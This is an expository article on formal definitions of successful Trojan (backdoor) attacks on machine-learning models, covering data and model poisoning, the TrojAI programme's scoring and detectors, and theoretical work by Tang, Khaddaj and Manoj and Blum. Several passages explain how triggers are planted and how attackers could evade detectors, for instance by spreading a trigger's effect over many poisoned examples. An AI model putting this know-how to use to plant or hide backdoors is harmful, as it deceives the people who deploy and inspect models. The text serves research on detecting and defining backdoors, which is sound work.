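# Formal definitions of a successful Trojan attack: when a poisoned model counts as close to a clean one

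## What a Trojan attack is, and what "close to the clean model" can mean

A Trojan attack plants hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works as its users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, it returns an output that the attacker chose in advance. Many researchers say "backdoor" instead of "Trojan". Work on these attacks began around 2017 with image classifiers and has since spread to language models, malware detectors and game-playing agents. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on them called TrojAI. Its test team trained more than 19,000 models, about half of them with Trojans.

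*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how the early image Trojans worked. The team pasted traffic signs onto street scenes and added a coloured polygon, red for instance, to some of the pictures. It then relabelled the marked pictures, giving signs of one class the label of another, and trained a classifier on the marked and unmarked pictures together. The classifier still labelled unmarked signs correctly, but it gave signs of the chosen class the attacker's label when they had the polygon on them. In symbols, the trigger is a function A that turns a picture x into the marked picture A(x), and the attacker's label is the target label t.

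Someone who buys such a model will probably test it on their own pictures, find it accurate and start using it. The attack therefore depends on the poisoned model passing for a clean one on inputs without the trigger. Researchers have proposed quite different definitions of exactly how close the two must be and which clean model to use for the comparison.

### Two routes into a model

The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies part of the training data, and the legitimate trainer unknowingly trains the Trojan into the model. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

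The poisoning ratio, ρ, is the fraction of the training data that is altered, and it varies widely between experiments. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) presents a public collection of clean and Trojan classifiers with ρ between 15 and 20 per cent, because the models did badly on clean pictures at ratios around 50 per cent and the trigger became unreliable below about 10 per cent. The attack in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) needed only about 50 altered pictures alongside some 600,000 clean ones, a ratio of less than 0.01 per cent.

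A direct change needs more access. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the attacker has to reach the learning system and modify it at will. But the attacker may then need very little data. Reese and colleagues describe methods that edit a few weights of a language model and use far fewer examples than ordinary retraining. They also mention attackers who change the architecture, the layout of the network's computations, and leave the weights alone.

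One attacker can use both routes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) uses the term "full control" for the case where a customer hands all of the training to an outside firm, since a dishonest firm can change the data, the training objective and everything else.

The attack route matters for the definitions because it affects whether a clean model actually exists. When an attacker edits a finished model, there is, at least in principle, an original that an inspector could compare with the altered copy. After data poisoning, a clean model may never have existed, and the term then refers to the model that the trainer would have obtained from unaltered data.

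### Some terms from learning theory

A classifier h takes an input x and returns a label. The clean distribution D gives the probability of each pair (x, y) of input and correct label when there is no attacker. The hypothesis class is the set of functions the model can represent; for a neural network, each setting of the weights gives one function in the class. A training algorithm takes a finite sample of labelled inputs and picks one function from the class.

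It usually picks by making a loss small. The loss ℓ(h(x), y) is a number for how badly the model's output fits the correct label. The simplest version, the 0–1 loss, is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss:

R(h) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Under the 0–1 loss, risk is the probability of a mistake, and a model's clean accuracy on a test set estimates one minus that probability. Because the training sample is random, some authors also average the risk over training sets.

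Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q lie. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event E:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)|, over all events E.

The total variation distance TV(P, Q) ranges from 0, when P and Q are identical, to 1, when they have no overlap. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time are 0.1 apart. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a model's risk under P differs from its risk under Q by at most TV(P, Q).

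If an attacker replaces a share ρ of the clean distribution with marked pictures that never occur in ordinary use, then ρ is also the total variation distance between the clean and poisoned training data. This is because the probability that a picture carries the mark rises from 0 to ρ, and no other event's probability changes by more.

### The two conditions

Informally, an attack succeeds if two things hold:

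1. On ordinary inputs, the poisoned model behaves normally.
2. On triggered inputs, the poisoned model returns the target label.

Both requirements date from the first papers. NIST credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, in 2017, and Chen and colleagues published theirs at about the same time. Chen and colleagues worked on face recognition and used a particular pair of glasses as the trigger, so that the system would identify anyone wearing them as the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. They required a high probability of the target label on such inputs, for example above 90 per cent, and test accuracy similar to that of a model trained on pristine data. Four years later Guo and colleagues wrote the same two requirements in general notation. TrojAI scored its models in much the same way, by clean accuracy and attack success rate.

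The target-label condition is fairly definite once A, t and the inputs that count are fixed. Guo and colleagues leave out inputs in the target class, since a clean model would also label those t. Some of TrojAI's triggers worked only on one class of sign or only in one part of the picture, so the set of inputs that count has to be narrower for them.

"Behaves normally" is vague, and published definitions interpret it differently. Guo and colleagues require the poisoned model and a benign one to have approximately equal accuracy on a clean test set. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) write the condition as f(x) = y, meaning that the poisoned model's output must equal the correct label. A poisoned model that repeats every mistake of a mediocre clean model meets the first condition but fails the second if the equation is taken literally. In their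 prose, however, Corallo and colleagues speak of preserving the model's performance, which implies a comparison with the clean model.

### A toy example with two weights

A very small model makes the differences easy to compute. Each input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂). In ordinary use, x₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and x₂ is always 0. The correct label is the sign of x₁. The model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and returns its sign.

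The clean model has weights (1, 0) and the poisoned model has weights (1, −0.1). The trigger adds (0, 20) to the input, and the target label is −1.

| Input | Correct label | Clean model's score | Poisoned model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (+1, 20), triggered | +1 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| (−1, 20), triggered | −1 | −1 | −1 − 2 = −3 |

The clean and poisoned models give the same scores on the two clean inputs. Adding the trigger changes the poisoned model's output for the +1 input from +1 to −1 and has no effect on the clean model. Only the +1 input counts towards the attack success rate, because the other already belongs to the target class, so the rate is 100 per cent.

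Either route leads to these weights. An attacker with access to the clean model simply subtracts 0.1 from the second weight. An attacker with access to the data can reach the same place if the trainer minimises the squared loss, the square of the difference between score and label. Say the attacker replaces a share ρ of the training data with the input (+1, 20) under the label −1. The expected loss becomes

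(1 − ρ)(w₁ − 1)² + ρ(w₁ + 20w₂ + 1)².

Both squares vanish when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.1, and nowhere else. This holds for any ρ above zero, however small. The training data can therefore lie as close as one likes to the clean data in total variation, and the best-fitting model is still the poisoned one. (A real training run would need more steps as ρ shrank, and a real network has other ways to fit the data.)

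### Which clean model?

Researchers have used four kinds of clean reference.

The ideal predictor is the rule with the lowest possible risk on the clean distribution, whether or not anyone has trained it. In the toy example, it is the sign of x₁ and makes no mistakes. But even the ideal predictor makes mistakes when the labels are noisy, as with blurred signs that two people would name differently.

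More often, the reference is a model trained on clean data with the same architecture and training algorithm. Chen and colleagues use this comparison, as do Guo and colleagues. Edraki and colleagues also mean this kind of model when they ask for accuracy on a par with the clean model.

If the attacker tampered with a finished model, the model from before the tampering can serve as a reference. It is the most specific of the four, and it shares the poisoned model's whole history up to the attack.

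Finally, one can compare the poisoned model with a distribution over clean models. Training normally starts from random weights, so an honest trainer who runs the procedure twice gets two different models. TrojAI's team relied on this. Reese and colleagues report that models trained from scratch with different random seeds had significantly different internal weights, whereas models the team made by adding Trojans to pre-trained networks had drifted little. How much honest runs differ has to be measured, but any difference makes "the clean model" an odd phrase, because there are many clean models.

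The toy example has the same feature. On clean data the expected squared loss is (w₁ − 1)², which does not depend on w₂. Gradient descent, which moves each weight according to its effect on the loss, brings w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its random initial value. A run that starts with w₂ at −0.1 therefore ends with exactly the poisoned model, without an attacker. The clean weights (1, 0) are one of infinitely many possible results of clean training. Adding a penalty on large weights would bring w₂ to 0 or near it, so the range of clean models depends on details of the training procedure as well as on the data.

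### Which comparison?

Once the reference model is fixed, one must also choose what to compare. The crudest choice is the score on a test set. Edraki and colleagues rejected a Trojan model as invalid if its validation accuracy was not close to a clean model's, and gave a difference of 2 per cent as an example. This is easy to check, but it shows little about whether the models agree on individual inputs. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time may err on the same inputs, or they may err on entirely different ones and so differ on 20 per cent of all inputs.

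Comparing predictions is stricter than comparing accuracies. The disagreement rate is the probability that two models give different outputs on an input from the clean distribution. If it is 1 per cent, the accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point, because only inputs on which the models disagree can contribute to the gap. But a small accuracy gap does not imply a low disagreement rate, as the two 90-per-cent models show. In the toy example, the accuracy gap and the disagreement rate are both zero even though the poisoned model contains a Trojan.

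One can also compare data distributions instead of models, but the result depends heavily on which two distributions one compares. In the toy example, the poisoned training data lie at distance ρ from the clean data, which may be tiny, but the triggered inputs alone lie at distance 1 from the clean inputs, because no clean input has x₂ = 20.

Measuring closeness by the distance between weights gives yet another answer. The clean and poisoned toy models are 0.1 apart. An unpoisoned model with weights (2, 0) gives the same label as the clean model, (1, 0), on every possible input, triggered or not, but it lies at distance 1, ten times as far away as the poisoned model. Setting the poisoned model's second weight to −1,000 would put it a thousand units away without changing any clean prediction. At least in a model this simple, the distance in weights can be small when behaviour differs and large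 when it doesn't.

If the reference is a distribution over clean models, it is natural to compare it with the distribution of models that the attacker produces. Suppose that honest training of the toy model draws the second weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and does not change it afterwards. An attacker who always delivers (1, −0.1) is at total variation distance 1 from the honest trainer, because an honest run produces any exact value with probability 0. Another attacker repeats the honest procedure until the second weight falls below −0.05, where the trigger starts to flip the +1 input. About 48 per cent of honest runs end there, so this attacker's distribution is at distance 0.52 from the honest one, even though an honest run could have produced any of the models this attacker delivers.

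## The two-score test used in the TrojAI programme, and what it cannot tell apart

TrojAI used test scores to decide whether a Trojan had been successfully planted in a model. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started work in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, came out in January 2026. The test team trained 19,264 models for its rounds, ranging from networks of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In most rounds, competing teams wrote software that took in a model and returned the probability that it contained a Trojan. The test team knew which models contained Trojans because it had built them.

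The TrojAI programme needed a rule for when an attempt to plant a Trojan had worked. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020), which describes open-source tools for producing poisoned datasets and models, gives one. It has the usual two conditions, that the model performs as the user expects on normal inputs and gives the attacker's label on triggered ones, but it lets the attacker set the required success rate.

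The software scores each classifier on three parts of the test data:

- all test inputs without the trigger,
- all test inputs with the trigger,
- the inputs without the trigger that belong to the classes the attacker tampered with in training.

The experiment by Karra and colleagues shows why the score on the tampered classes is useful. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to read a marked 4 as a 5. About one digit in ten is a 4, so a network that read half of the unmarked 4s as 5s and made no other mistakes would still score about 95 per cent on the whole clean test set, but only 50 per cent on the unmarked 4s.

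Karra and colleagues trained 2,160 of these networks, 15 for each of 144 settings, and analysed those that reached 95 per cent accuracy both with and without the trigger. When the trigger always sat in the same place, nearly all the networks reached that accuracy. When one of the two trigger shapes appeared at random places and the poisoning percentage was 40 or 50, at most 4 of the 15 networks in any setting did. The team also ran an early detector, Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and checks whether any stands out. It flagged only about 18 per cent of the poisoned networks.

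The 95 per cent is a fixed pass mark, so the test does not compare the poisoned network with a clean one, and "behaves normally" means little more than "is good enough to use". Later TrojAI rounds used similar pass marks. For a question-answering round, the test team required an F1 score (a measure of answer quality that runs from 0 to 1) above 0.75 on both clean and triggered data. For a language-model round, it required a score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and a success rate above 95 per cent for every trigger.

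### Equal accuracy, different predictions

Suppose an inspector does have a clean model for comparison, and both it and the suspect model are 95 per cent accurate. Like the two 90-per-cent models earlier, they may err on entirely different inputs, and would then disagree on 10 per cent of all inputs. In general, two models with accuracy a can disagree on at most a fraction 2(1 − a) of inputs. If there are only two labels and the models' errors are independent, these two disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of inputs, close to the maximum.

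An attacker can hide a trigger within that margin even if users sometimes set it off by accident. Some of TrojAI's text triggers were common phrases. Suppose such a phrase appears in one in a thousand ordinary inputs and the model gets every one of those inputs wrong. Its accuracy then falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would notice the loss, because a test set of 10,000 inputs measures an accuracy of 95 per cent with a standard error of about 0.2 points.

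It is better to compare the two models' predictions input by input. If they disagree with probability p, then the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent clean samples is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

To reduce this chance to 5 per cent, the inspector needs about ln(20)/p samples, or roughly 3/p. That is 300 samples for a disagreement rate of 1 per cent, 3,000 for 0.1 per cent and 3 million for one in a million. Conversely, an inspector who finds no disagreement in 3,000 samples can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

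This assumes that a single disagreement is enough to raise suspicion, which is not true if the reference is a clean model from a separate training run, because two clean runs also disagree now and then. Suppose clean runs disagree on 3 per cent of inputs and the Trojan raises the rate to 3.1 per cent. The inspector then needs about 116,000 samples for the extra 0.1 percentage points to equal two standard errors, even if they know the clean rate exactly.

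If the trigger never occurs in ordinary use, no number of clean samples will help. In the toy example with two weights, p is 0. Attackers have good reason to aim for this. Karra and colleagues note that a rare trigger does not go off in normal operation, so it does not hurt the model's performance there.

### A trigger that works on every model

The condition on triggered inputs has a gap of its own. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, start from the usual definition, which they write as

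f_b(A(x)) = t ≠ f_P(x).

Here f_b is the poisoned model and f_P is a benign model that gives the correct label. The formula puts no limit on the trigger function A. A could therefore discard the input and return a real picture of the target class. If the target is "speed limit", A could replace a photograph of a stop sign with a photograph of a speed-limit sign. Any decent classifier will label the new picture "speed limit", so a clean model meets the definition of a Trojaned one. It would also pass the TrojAI test, because it would have the clean accuracy of a clean model and an attack success rate near 100 per cent.

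Tang and colleagues, who go on to measure the distance between the clean task and the Trojan task, first repair the definition. They require

f_b(A(x)) = t, where f_P(x) ≠ t and f_P(A(x)) ≠ t.

The benign model must not return the target label on the triggered input either. The backdoor region is the set of inputs where this holds. Outside this region, the poisoned model must treat A(x) as the benign model does.

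In the toy example, the trigger that adds (0, 20) still counts, because the clean model labels (+1, 20) as +1 while the poisoned model labels it −1. A trigger that replaces every input with (−1, 0) no longer counts, because the clean model also labels that input −1.

The drawback of the repair is that attack success now depends on the clean reference too. Tang and colleagues describe f_P as a model that outputs the correct label, which makes it an ideal predictor. But a clean model may be vulnerable to an adversarial patch, a sticker designed after training to make the network err. Suppose the sticker makes this model label most stop signs "speed limit". A person and the ideal predictor would both still call the sign a stop sign, so all the conditions hold and the clean model again counts as Trojaned.

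Using another trained model as f_P does not fully solve this, since a sticker may work on one clean model and fail on another. The problem disappears only if f_P is the same model before any tampering. An untouched model is then compared with itself, so it can't return t on A(x) while f_P returns something else. But the buyer of a finished model rarely has the original.

### Ordinary errors, adversarial examples and "natural Trojans"

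TrojAI met the same difficulty in practice. Reese and colleagues point out that a network that consistently mislabels one category may contain a Trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples pose a similar problem. Someone finds them after training, in a network that nobody poisoned, but they produce behaviour very similar to a Trojan's.

The test team therefore tried to make its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could. False positives were still a major issue throughout the programme, and the competing teams had to write filters to remove them. Many of these false positives turned out to be ordinary misclassifications.

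The final report also discusses "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a clean model picks up from ordinary data and that someone could exploit like a planted trigger. (Its chapter on image models calls these "natural vulnerabilities" instead, because "Trojan" implies intent.) In the report's example, a network that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility might learn to associate football pitches with schools, and an army could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

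To find clean models that looked Trojaned, researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. Their counts for the first 12 rounds add up to 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7 per cent. The share was 1 per cent in round 11 and 14 per cent in rounds 1 and 5.

The misjudged models tended to have had more adversarial training, in which a network is trained on deliberately perturbed inputs. This is awkward because the test team wanted robust models so that Trojans would stand out from adversarial examples. In round 5, half of the misjudged models had also been trained on the same dataset, one of 11 in use. But neither pattern appeared in every round, and the counts do not show that the models had real weaknesses. The detectors may have performed poorly on certain datasets.

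In a more direct study, researchers searched for weaknesses in the traffic-sign models of round 11. They optimised patches to make a model mislabel signs consistently, and tried several sizes and positions on both clean and poisoned models. Large patches worked reliably even on clean models. A 48-pixel patch in the corner of a 256-by-256-pixel picture was big enough for the model to treat it as the main sign, which makes it similar to Tang and colleagues' trivial trigger. Small patches on the sign itself, about the size of TrojAI's own triggers, worked less well and much less consistently.

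In some poisoned models, the search found the planted trigger. Among the small patches that worked more than 80 per cent of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73 per cent produced the attacker's label. When the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities were milder than planted triggers, which worked almost 100 per cent of the time, and that these vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's results. This is reasonable for round 11, but the difference is one of degree, and it exists partly because the test team engineered its triggers to be reliable. If an attacker accepted a 50 per cent success rate, the trigger would be much harder to distinguish from a clean model's natural weaknesses.

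Another part of the report tries to measure natural vulnerability without any patches. The researchers trained a network on satellite photographs and looked for circumstances in which its error rate changed although the true class stayed the same. For military facilities, the error rate for pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed very clearly from the rate at other times, with a z-score of −14.3. (Chance alone seldom gives a single comparison a z-score beyond 2 in either direction.)

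The result is weaker evidence than it appears. The method assumes that the hour, the location and the cloud cover vary independently, which is doubtful for satellites that pass over each region on a schedule. It also counts errors of any kind, whereas a Trojan has to produce a particular label. The paper describes the analysis as exploratory.

There is even less evidence for language models. The report defines natural Trojans in them as harmful behaviour that arises from patterns in untampered training data. But the experiments in that chapter, which include a clean model as well as poisoned ones, study only the effects of deliberately planted triggers, so they don't show how common natural Trojans are.

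### Trojans that work only some of the time

Since the attacker sets the success rate, a model can fail the TrojAI test and still contain a Trojan. The test team had a large stock of leftover models, some of which had missed its pass marks. Some of these were accurate on clean data but responded to their triggers too rarely to pass.

A low success rate may be all an attacker needs. If a trigger works 30 per cent of the time and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, at least one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. (The attempts have to vary, of course, as many models give the same answer to the same input every time.)

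The researchers ran the competing teams' detectors on these weaker Trojans. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen Trojan model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

In the question-answering round, the official Trojan models had F1 scores above 0.75 on triggered data, while most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on the weaker ones, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. In the language-model round, four detectors reached a perfect 1.0 on the official test set. Their results on the weaker Trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

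The language-model result rests on only 12 weaker models, which is too few to conclude that weak Trojans are harder to find in language models generally. In both rounds, detectors recognised at least some Trojans that failed the official test. TrojAI's pass mark therefore separates strong Trojans from the rest, but groups weak Trojans with clean models.

### When a trigger is just another feature

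There may be no general way to tell Trojans from natural weaknesses. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature of the data without assumptions about the clean data or the attack. They consider a defender who has the training set and wants to find the altered examples in it, whereas the TrojAI teams received finished models.

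Their set-up is as follows. Fix a training algorithm and a clean training set S. Write f(z; S) for some measure of how a model trained on S performs on an example z, which consists of an input and its label. The performance of S on another set S′ is the average

Perf(S → S′) = (1/|S′|) · Σ f(z; S), summed over the examples z in S′.

The attacker may alter at most a fraction α of S, so α is an upper limit on the poisoning ratio ρ. They split S into a part S_P to poison and a part S_C to leave alone. They then apply a trigger function τ to S_P, which adds the trigger and may also change the label. The altered examples are P = τ(S_P), and the victim trains on S_C ∪ P. The attack must satisfy two conditions for the inputs S′ that the attacker cares about:

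- Effectiveness: Perf(S_C ∪ P → τ(S′)) is large.
- Imperceptibility: Perf(S_C ∪ P → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′).

This improves on a pass mark because it compares the poisoned model with what the same algorithm would have produced from the clean data. But it compares only averages, and "≈" has no stated tolerance, so two models can satisfy it and still disagree on many inputs. The trivial trigger also satisfies it. If τ replaces each example with a correctly labelled picture of the target class, training on the result works well and both conditions hold.

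Khaddaj and colleagues support their argument with examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one, they generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat photographs. The altered photographs were unusual but not absurd, and their labels were still correct. Adding a hat to a picture of something else made a model trained on this data more likely to label it "cat".

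In another example, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures made models more likely to answer "deer".

Suppose a training set contains a number of pictures of cats in hats. A photographer may have happened to collect them, or an attacker may have inserted exactly the same pictures. A detector that sees only the training set must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, as Khaddaj and colleagues admit, and a person might well have spotted them. But the argument still holds as long as an attacker could have chosen pictures that might occur naturally.

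Traditional statistical methods avoid this problem by assuming a lot about the clean data. For instance, if clean measurements follow a bell curve, a cluster far from the centre is suspicious, but no one has a comparable description of natural photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues therefore look for the assumptions behind existing defences and find that each can fail in its own way. Some defences assume that altered examples form a separate group in the network's internal representation, so an attacker who knows this can design examples that blend in. Defences that assume the trigger is small can miss a larger one, such as a hat. One defence assumes that the altered examples don't help the model on clean data, but this assumption fails if the attacker leaves the labels correct and chooses suitable examples.

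Other defences guarantee safety against any attack below a certain size. They assume that a model can do well using only features that occur in many training examples. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic because many useful features occur in only a few.

### How plausible is the strongest-feature assumption?

Since some assumption is unavoidable, they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as a function φ that returns 1 if an input has some property and 0 if it does not. "Contains cat ears" and "contains the trigger" are both features.

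To define strength, they imagine training on many random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the model's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples have it. (The example under test must not be among them.) The strength at k is the gain from one more such example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Measuring this directly takes a lot of computation. To illustrate the definitions, Khaddaj and colleagues planted a small red square in 1 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

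Their detection algorithm flags and removes the training examples that carry the strongest feature. They prove guarantees for it under the assumption and report that an efficient approximation works against a variety of standard attacks.

The argument for the assumption is that it ties detection to the success of the attack. By this reasoning, if another feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's choice first. An attacker who weakens the trigger to escape detection also makes the attack less effective.

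But the attacker has another option. The total effect of the planted examples is the sum of the individual gains:

g(|P|) − g(0) = s(0) + s(1) + … + s(|P| − 1).

An attacker can therefore spread the same total effect over more examples. Suppose the attack raises g, the probability of the target label, from 0.05 to 0.95. The average gain per planted example is 0.009 with 100 examples and 0.0009 with 1,000. The limit α prevents the attacker from spreading the effect further, so the assumption is more plausible when α is small.

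Natural features can be very strong by this measure. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves mention rare dog breeds, where each extra picture quickly improves a model's accuracy on the breed. If 40 pictures raise that accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9, the average gain is 0.02 per picture, more than twice the gain per example in the attack with 100 examples. Their objection to defences that rely on common features also applies here. If many useful features occur in only a few examples, clean data contain many features with a large effect per example.

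A defender also has reason to prefer one strong feature to another. Pasting a whole dog of the rare breed over a picture makes the model name the breed, but that answer is now correct. This is the trivial trigger again, which Tang and colleagues' condition on f_P would exclude. Deleting the dog pictures would only make the model worse. The tennis ball is a harder case, because a photograph of a bird with a small ball in the corner is still mainly a photograph of a bird.

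Khaddaj and colleagues note that in practice one would restrict φ to some class of valid features. A restriction could exclude whole dogs, but the defender would need to know which features are legitimate, and the defender lacks that knowledge about the data. Every training set, even a clean one, also has a strongest feature, so a defender who always removes the examples that carry it, without some cut-off, will sometimes throw away good data.

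The assumption seems most plausible for an artificial patch on a small number of mislabelled pictures. The rest of such a picture points to a different label, so the model can fit the example only by learning something about the patch or by memorising the picture. The assumption is less convincing for the hats, because a model can learn to label a cat in a hat from the cat alone, so each hat may add little. It is also less convincing for Trojans with a success rate of 30 per cent, because their planted examples have a smaller total effect.

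## Manoj and Blum: room in the model class for a second rule

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) ask when poisoned data can produce a Trojan. They conclude that an attack is possible if the hypothesis class contains a function that follows the correct rule on ordinary inputs and the attacker's rule on triggered ones. They also argue that no attack can fully succeed without such a function.

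### The learning problem

The labels are +1 and −1. The hypothesis class H contains a true classifier h*, which labels every input correctly. The learner uses empirical risk minimisation (ERM): it picks a function from H that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker knows the clean distribution D and h*. They take m inputs whose true label is not the target label t, apply the trigger A to them, label the results t and add them to the learner's clean sample.

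The attacker has to choose the trigger A from a given set F. Every trigger in F must preserve the true label, so that h*(A(x)) = h*(x) with probability 1 on clean inputs. This rules out the trivial trigger that replaces a stop sign with a real speed-limit sign.

Given a tolerance ε_adv and a failure probability δ, the attacker chooses t, A and m, and succeeds if three conditions hold:

1. Every poisoned example is mislabelled: it has the form (A(x), t), but h*(A(x)) ≠ t.
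2. Some function in H makes no errors on the clean and poisoned examples together.
3. For every size of the clean sample, with probability at least 1 − δ, ERM returns a classifier ĥ with

Pr[ ĥ(A(x)) = t | h*(x) ≠ t ] ≥ 1 − ε_adv.

The first condition excludes attacks with correct labels, such as the hats on cats. The third requires the same m to work for every size of clean sample, so the poisoning ratio can be arbitrarily small if the learner collects enough clean data.

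None of the conditions requires ĥ to be accurate on clean inputs. If the clean sample is empty, a model that outputs t for every input meets all three. Accuracy instead comes from the learner, because a function that fits a large clean sample without errors will very probably have a clean error of at most some small ε_clean. The clean reference here is the ideal predictor h*, which makes no mistakes, so the clean error of ĥ is also its disagreement rate with h*. This removes the gap between equal accuracy and equal predictions that weakened the TrojAI test, but only because the clean labels contain no noise.

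### VC dimension and memorization capacity

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the usual way to express how large a sample must be. It is the largest number of points that the functions in H can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers in the plane whose boundary is a line through the origin can give two points all four combinations of labels, unless the points lie on one line with the origin. They can never give three points all eight combinations, so their VC dimension is 2. The corresponding classifiers in d dimensions have VC dimension d.

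If H has VC dimension V, a sample of about (V + log(1/δ))/ε examples is enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With probability 1 − δ, every function in H that fits such a sample without errors is then wrong on at most a share ε of new inputs from the same distribution. (Christiano and colleagues later use the VC dimension as a limit on what a defender can do.)

The VC dimension counts flexibility everywhere, including on ordinary inputs, where clean data already fix the labels. Manoj and Blum want to count only what is left over. They say that H can memorise k sets X₁, …, X_k on top of h* if the sets are non-empty and do not overlap, and if for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k there is a function ĥ in H such that

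ĥ(x) = bᵢ for all x in Xᵢ, and Pr[ ĥ(x) = h*(x) ] = 1 for x drawn from D.

The memorization capacity is the largest such k, that is, the largest number of sets irrelevant to the clean distribution that the model can label arbitrarily without changing its behaviour on clean data. When the attacker is limited to the triggers in F, the capacity counts only sets that a trigger in F can produce. Each of these sets consists of the triggered versions of all clean inputs whose true label is not t.

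The capacity is never larger than the VC dimension. If we pick one point from each of the k sets, the functions in H can label these points in every possible way, so the VC dimension is at least k.

In the toy example with two weights, every model with w₁ > 0 labels both clean inputs correctly, whatever w₂ is, because clean inputs have no component in the second direction. The label of any other input then depends only on the ratio c = w₂/w₁. The triggered input (+1, 20) gets the label −1 if c is below −0.05 and +1 if c is above it, so either label is compatible with perfect accuracy on clean data. Two inputs cannot take all four combinations of labels, because each contributes one threshold for c and two thresholds divide the line into only three pieces. The capacity is therefore 1, while the VC dimension is 2.

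### The two theorems

By the first theorem, if the capacity with respect to F is at least 1, then F contains a trigger with which the attack succeeds. The number m of poisoned examples the attacker needs is on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/ε_adv and does not depend on how many clean examples the learner has.

The proof starts from the definition of capacity, which implies that H contains a function that returns t on all triggered inputs and agrees with h* on clean inputs with probability 1. This function makes no errors on the training set, so any function that ERM returns must also make none. The poisoned examples are a random sample of triggered inputs, so the VC bound applies to them separately, and any function that fits them all returns t on at least a 1 − ε_adv fraction of triggered inputs. The same argument applied to the clean examples shows that the clean error is small. With a capacity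 of k, the attacker can plant k triggers at once.

In the toy example, a model makes no training errors only if w₁ > 0 and w₁ + 20w₂ < 0. Every model that ERM can return therefore contains the Trojan, even if the training set has only one poisoned example.

The second theorem shows, conversely, that the attacker cannot meet the conditions if the capacity is zero. Manoj and Blum assume, for contradiction, that the attack works at every error level, however small. Let X be the set of triggered inputs. If clean inputs were in X with positive probability, the poisoned model would get most of them wrong, and its clean error could not fall below a certain level. So X has probability zero under D. The poisoned model labels X as t and h* gives it the other label, so H can label X either way, and the capacity is at least 1.

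The last step has a gap, because X counts only if a single function both labels it t and agrees with h* with probability 1, while the attack only supplies functions that get closer and closer to this. Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, h* is −1 below ½ and +1 above it, and the trigger sends every +1 input to the point 2, where h* is also +1. Let H contain h* and, for each n ≥ 3, a function hₙ that returns −1 at the point 2 and otherwise differs from h* only between 0 and 1/n. For any finite training set, some hₙ makes no errors, while h* mislabels the poisoned examples. The attack therefore succeeds at every error level, although the capacity is zero. Adding the limit of the hₙ to the class would raise the capacity to 1. This failure cannot occur in a finite class, such as the weight settings a computer can store, so it matters little in practice.

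### Linear classifiers with and without room

Manoj and Blum's main example generalises the toy example. If clean data fill only an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. Image data have many nearly unused directions. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black. The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused. A random direction works with high probability if d is at least on the order of s·log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the distance that clean inputs keep from the boundary. This is because a random vector in a high-dimensional space lies almost entirely outside any small subspace.

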